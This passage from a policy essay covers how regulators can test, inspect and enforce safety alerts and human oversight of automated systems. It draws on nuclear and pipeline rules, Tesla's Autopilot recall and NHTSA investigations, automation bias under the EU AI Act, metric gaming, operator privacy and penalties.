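Choosing a tester involves a similar trade-off. The maker knows the system, owns the simulator and can fix faults quickly, but it wants the test to succeed. An independent body has less to gain from a pass, but it may miss failures that only an engineer on the project would think of. If the maker chooses and pays that body, it isn't fully independent, because a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. NUREG-0711 allows testers to work for the same organisation as the designers, provided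 they were never part of the design team. NRC staff may observe the trials.

For most alerts, the maker could run the test under those conditions and give the regulator the recordings. The regulator would approve the plan, watch some sessions and add a few scenarios that the maker has not seen. For alerts that guard against rapid, fatal harm, an independent body should run the test, and the regulator should choose that body and collect its fee from the maker. The deployer should also test the alert, because the maker's participants may differ from its own staff. A hospital that buys a tested alarm could run a smaller test on its own wards, mainly to find out whether its staffing and layout slow people down.

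A clause could cover the main points:

Before approval, the provider must test every alert that it counts as a safeguard. Participants must represent the eventual operators and must not know when the alert will come. Before the test, the provider must register the scenarios, the number of participants and the pass criteria with the regulator. The scenarios must include some with several simultaneous failures and some that need no action. The provider must report every test it starts.

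### When an update needs a new test

Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat an experiment after software updates or changes in staff. Testing 59 people after every update would be impractical for a product that changes weekly, but a provider that never repeats the test may end up selling a version of the system that nobody has tested.

NUREG-0711 calls for a new validation if a plant modification may change what staff do, change the demands of a task, such as its complexity or workload, or affect displays and procedures in a way that could make performance worse. Minor changes that should have little effect on workload or errors may not need one. The manual also recommends including experienced users of the old version in the new test, because old habits can cause errors. For example, an operator who has learned that the left button silences the alarm may press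 it by reflex after an update has given it another function.

For software, including AI, the triggers might be:

| Change | What the provider should do |
| --- | --- |
| A repair that leaves the alerts and the operator's task unchanged | Record the reason for not testing |
| A new threshold or detection model | Measure missed and true alerts again, and test with operators if the number or reliability of alerts moves outside the range already tested |
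| New wording, sound, colour or position of an alert | Test that alert with operators |
| A shorter time budget, more systems per operator or a different fallback | Repeat the full test |
| A new group of users, such as consumers instead of trained staff | Repeat the full test with that group |

An update to an AI model can affect the operator's task but is easy to overlook because the screen looks the same afterwards. If the new model asks for approval four times as often, reviewers may start accepting requests without reading them. If it makes fewer mistakes, they may stop checking for them.

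Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each lengthen the response by five seconds may each look harmless, but together they take 50 seconds from the time budget. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested with operators, rather than with the previous release. An urgent security fix could go out first and be tested with operators within a fixed period.

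Repeating a test helps only if the original test was sound. After Boeing changed MCAS in March 2016, pilots reassessed its hazards in a motion simulator, and the hazard classification stayed the same. Repeating tests that did not simulate a faulty sensor could not show how crews would respond to one. Before repeating a test, the provider should check that its scenarios cover every failure the provider has learned about since the previous test.

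## Inspecting alerts in service and enforcing the rule

A test before approval measures how a sample of operators responded on a few chosen days. Once the system is in use, an inspector has to determine from records whether operators still notice its alerts and act in time. The useful records are the alert log, the times of operators' actions, the list of inhibited alerts, staff rotas, training files and incident reports.

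Any of these records can be misleading on its own, so the inspector should compare them. If the rota names two operators for a night but the log contains actions from only one login, someone was probably working alone. If an operator answered a safeguard alarm in March, the training file should show that they had already passed an exercise on it. For each incident, the log should show which alert came first and how long before the harm.

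### The pipeline rule's monthly search

The US pipeline rule requires companies to carry out a monthly search that an inspector can check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the search covers inhibited and false alarms. It also covers readings taken "off scan", which the system no longer updates, and readings that somebody has replaced with a fixed value. Both are easy to overlook. If a technician sets a tank's level to 60% during a repair and forgets to undo it, the alarm still appears to be switched on but cannot sound.

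PHMSA, the regulator, counts an alarm as false if it could mislead a controller into believing in a condition that doesn't exist. An alarm set off by a maintenance test is false if nobody told the controller about the test. An inspector can check this by comparing the technicians' work orders with the alarm log.

PHMSA expects companies to return faulty alarms to service promptly. They should keep a list of problems, with the date they found each one, the planned repair, its completion date and the reason for the schedule. They should also look for common causes. An inspector can test the process by choosing an alarm that is inhibited today and looking for it in last month's list. If the alarm was already inhibited then and isn't on the list, the process isn't working.

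Companies must keep records that demonstrate compliance, and must document why any departure from their own procedures was necessary for safe operation. An entry that gives only the date of the work is usually inadequate. PHMSA suggests keeping records for at least a year or for the last two periodic tests, whichever is longer. Yearly reviews can be 15 months apart, so this may mean keeping some records for two and a half years. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs looks short by comparison, since a deployer that reviewed its alerts once a year could have deleted half of the year's logs by then.

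If PHMSA sets no deadline, a company has 45 days to hand over its documents. The company could edit them in that time, so an inspector who suspects a problem should copy the alarm log on the first day.

### What an automated car records

Cars with automated lane keeping have to store their own evidence. UN Regulation 157 requires an entry, with the date and time, whenever the driver switches the system on or off, the car issues a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, the fallback begins, the car detects a collision, or a severe failure occurs. For a takeover request, the entry must include the cause:

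- a planned event, such as the driver's exit
- an unplanned event, such as roadworks
- a driver who seems unavailable
- a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled the belt
- a system failure
- the driver's use of the brake or accelerator

If the car issued a request at 14:02:10 and the driver took over by steering at 14:02:13, the response took about three seconds. From many such entries, an inspector could calculate how often the fallback had to start and whether response times vary with the cause of the request. But the entries show only how fast a driver responded, and by that measure the phone users in the British simulator study would rank among the best drivers.

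The data stay in the car, and national law decides who may read them, so they are mainly useful for investigating a single crash. A regulator that wants to supervise a whole fleet should also require manufacturers to report the number of requests by cause, the slowest 5% of response times and the share of requests that ended in the fallback.

### Reading a log

The invented log below covers one night at a control desk for storage tanks. The company counts the alarms marked "urgent" as safeguards.

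| Time | Alarm | Acknowledged after | What the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01:12 | Gas detector 7 | 20 seconds | Sent a colleague, who found no gas |
| 01:50 | Gas detector 7 | 95 seconds | Sent a colleague, who found no gas |
| 02:31 | Gas detector 7 | 6 minutes | Nothing |
| 02:44 | Gas detector 7 | 10 seconds | Inhibited the alarm |
| 04:02 | Pump 2 stopped | 15 seconds | Opened the pump display |
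| 04:03 | Low flow, line 2 | 70 seconds | Opened the flow display |
| 04:03 | High level, tank 4 (urgent) | 4 minutes | Closed the valve after 6 minutes |
| 04:04 | Low pressure, line 2 | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| 05:30 | High level, tank 1 (urgent) | 1 second | Nothing |
| 05:31 | Filter 3 blocked | 1 second | Nothing |
| 05:33 | High level, tank 6 (urgent) | 1 second | Nothing |

The gas detector entries suggest that the operator came to mistrust the alarm, because they responded more slowly after each wasted check and then switched it off. This was a reasonable reaction to a detector that was probably faulty, so the inspector should ask whether anyone ordered a repair and whether the next shift knew that the alarm was off.

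The operator seems to have been overloaded between 04:02 and 04:04, when four alarms arrived. The operator dealt with them in order of arrival, although the third was the urgent one. Closing the valve took six minutes, which exceeded the five-minute pass criterion set for this alarm before approval but was within the shortest time budget of seven minutes. The pump probably caused both line 2 alarms, so combining them with the pump alarm would be a better remedy than telling the operator to hurry.

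The last three entries look like automatic clicking, but an operator who was already watching two planned fillings might also silence the expected alarms at once. The inspector should check which display was open at the time and whether the filling stopped on schedule.

Response times can also show whether reviewers read the requests that AI agents send them. A 60-word request takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so somebody who approves it in two seconds can't have read it. If reviewers spend two seconds on harmless and dangerous requests alike, their approval doesn't protect against the dangerous ones.

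### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla responded to a safety defect in Autopilot mainly by adding alerts. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles.

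NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency set aside 377 because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died.

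Most of these drivers had time to react. In 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

The drivers had also met Tesla's criteria for attention. An inspector who checked only whether drivers answered their reminders would have found nothing wrong.

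In another group of 55 crashes from the agency's detailed analysis, the driver seems to have unknowingly cancelled the steering assistance by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off its steering assistance. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a permissive system.

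Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) accepts that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It also records that Tesla did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a free software update, which NHTSA later divided into five parts:

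| Problem | Tesla's change |
| --- | --- |
| The driver doesn't realise that steering assistance is off | An optional setting that also cancels the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as signals |
| The driver stops paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments |
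| The driver stops paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether the car can use its cabin camera |
| Alerts are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the central screen, in two models |

Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, across all three crash types it had identified earlier. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the setting meant to reduce confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Fortune (2024) quoted Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying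 that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of this kind, but not whether it helped. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year before September 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in four and a half months would be a fall of about three-quarters. But the later count was preliminary, and cars received the update gradually. A fair comparison needs crashes per mile for cars with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of both groups. It also asked for the number of warnings and suspensions.

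The update had reached 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how drivers behave. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry.

Meanwhile, other evidence of inattention has accumulated. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the safeguards when drivers cover the camera or wear sunglasses or hats. In November, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving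 (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The federal records are partly redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what part the system played.

### When more alerts are the wrong remedy

A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD concerns alerts that came too late. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency has reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were failing, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

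Better alerts might well prevent crashes like these, because a driver may not know that the cameras can no longer see. In the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was usually in plain view, and the driver wasn't looking or expected the car to handle it. Larger text on the screen does little to fix either problem. Stronger remedies change what the system does, for example by stopping it from switching on outside the roads it was designed for, letting the driver steer without cancelling the assistance, or locking out inattentive drivers. Tesla adopted the lockout, but it tightened the checks off the motorway instead of preventing drivers from using the system there.

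In Tesla's defence, a software update can reach two million cars quickly, and banning the system on some roads would also affect attentive drivers. More alerts are therefore a reasonable first step, but they should be temporary. When a company proposes them, the regulator should require it to set a deadline for improving a specific figure, such as the share of hazards for which drivers brake late. If the figure has not improved by then, the company should have to restrict the system.

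NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July as part of the FSD investigation, is a good model of what to measure. The agency asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. For each crash, the agency asked for the number and type of alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact.

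### Proving automation bias

It is hard to prove that a person trusted a system too much. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think providers may treat this as a duty to print a notice. They read Article 14 as requiring effective oversight, so the provider's measures must work, and automation bias in practice could be evidence of a breach.

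However, a legal case usually concerns one failure, and a single decision will rarely prove bias. Suppose that attentive reviewers accept 10% of bad outputs, inattentive reviewers accept 40%, and one reviewer in five is inattentive. If a reviewer accepts one bad output, the chance that they are inattentive rises only from 20% to 50%. But if each reviewer judges 20 bad outputs, about 1% of attentive reviewers and 87% of inattentive ones would accept six or more.

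Laux and Ruschemeier point out that repeating the original situation as an experiment would usually cost too much. There may also be no agreed right answer. In one of their examples, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, yet the employer might still judge the selection fair. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only viable proof. The expert would review the working conditions, the information that overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions.

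A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by enforcing duties that it can measure. The inspector doesn't need to know what a reviewer was thinking if the rule limits the number of requests per hour, requires test cases with known answers, and sets a minimum share of the errors that reviewers must catch. A company that exceeds the limit or fails the test breaks the rule even if nobody has been harmed. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a duty aimed only at excessive trust may encourage providers to make people reject good advice, so the test cases should include correct outputs.

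The awareness duty would still have some use, because it would be easy to catch a provider that gave overseers no information about automation bias.

### Figures that invite evasion

Companies can improve almost any figure that a rule relies on without making anyone safer:

| Figure | How a company can improve it cheaply | How an inspector can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms in ten minutes | Suppress alarms | Compare stored sensor readings with the alarm log |
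| Time to acknowledge | Tell staff to click first and look later | Measure the time until someone operates the equipment |
| Number of inhibited alarms | Switch them back on for the day of the monthly search | Ask for the list on a random date |
| Share of true alerts | Label doubtful alerts as true | Have an outsider label a sample again |
| Crashes with the system on | Have the system switch off just before impact | Count any use in the seconds before the crash |

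The last check is already standard. In its two Tesla inquiries, NHTSA asked about crashes in which Autopilot was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or FSD in the 15 seconds before.

Comparing stored readings with the alarm log is probably the most valuable check. If the level in tank 4 passed the alarm threshold 40 times in a month and the log contains 25 alarms, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 15. Some alarms are legitimately suppressed, for instance while a tank is empty for cleaning, so the company should be able to explain each missing alarm. This method also finds some missed alerts, though not those caused by a faulty sensor.

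Incident reports can be late or missing even when nobody intends to evade anything. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had reported a fatal November 2023 crash, one of the nine in the FSD investigation, seven months after it happened. Limits in how Tesla labelled its data may also have led to under-reporting. Its cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes known to the police.

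A clause on logs could make evasion harder:

The deployer must log every alert, every action an operator takes in response, and every change to an alert's threshold or status, with the time and the reason. People whose performance the log measures must not be able to edit it. If part of the log is missing, the regulator may treat alerts from the missing period as unanswered unless the deployer shows otherwise.

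### The privacy of operators

Detailed logs also record how people work, and the most revealing evidence is the most intrusive. A camera could show whether an operator was looking at the screen when an alarm sounded, but it would also record them eating, yawning and talking to colleagues. In its Autopilot inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla for the date of every warning strike, listed by each car's identification number. These records could link a lapse of attention to a particular household.

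Monitoring can also damage the evidence. If managers rank operators by how quickly they acknowledge alarms, operators will click sooner and read less. They may also stop reporting misleading alerts if the same records could later be used against them.

The rule should therefore require only the least intrusive data needed to answer the question. For most alerts, times and actions are enough. Where a camera is necessary, as in a car, the system can analyse the image on the spot and keep only the result, such as "eyes off the road for six seconds". Routine reports can combine data from all operators, although this won't hide identities in a team of four, where everyone knows who worked the night shift. The rule could allow access to named records only after an accident or on a specific suspicion, and it should require the company to delete them after a fixed period.

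The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals do not count tiredness as an emotion, so a company may still use a detector that warns a drowsy driver.

### Penalties

To deter evasion, a fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed what the evasion saves. Suppose that suppressing alarms saves a company €200,000 a year in staff costs, and that the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering it. With a fine below €2 million, the company would still profit on average from suppressing them. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the duties on providers and deployers, with lower limits for small companies.

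Fines matter most before an accident. The 2010 spill at Marshall cost Enbridge more than $1 billion to clean up, and PHMSA's civil penalty of $3.7 million added very little to that. But a company that has so far avoided an accident pays nothing for inhibited alarms and overloaded operators unless an inspector finds them. The regulator should set fines for such breaches according to how long they lasted and how many alerts they affected. It should reduce the fine for a company that reports the problem itself, and increase it sharply for missing or altered records. For a serious breach, an order to assign fewer vehicles to each operator or run the plant at a lower rate may remove the danger faster than a fine.

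Individuals should face penalties mainly for what they do deliberately. Penalties can deter a manager from ordering staff to hide alarms before an inspection, or an engineer from altering a log. An operator who misses the third alarm in two minutes has not chosen to, and punishing them would teach their colleagues to conceal mistakes. US aviation has a useful precedent, in which the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who unintentionally break a rule and promptly report it to a confidential programme run by NASA.

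Some operators will still deserve punishment, such as a remote supervisor who sleeps through a shift after proper rest or who tapes over the attention camera. Even then, the regulator should ask why the company did not notice. If the log shows unanswered requests every Sunday night for three months, the company had evidence of the problem and did not act on it.
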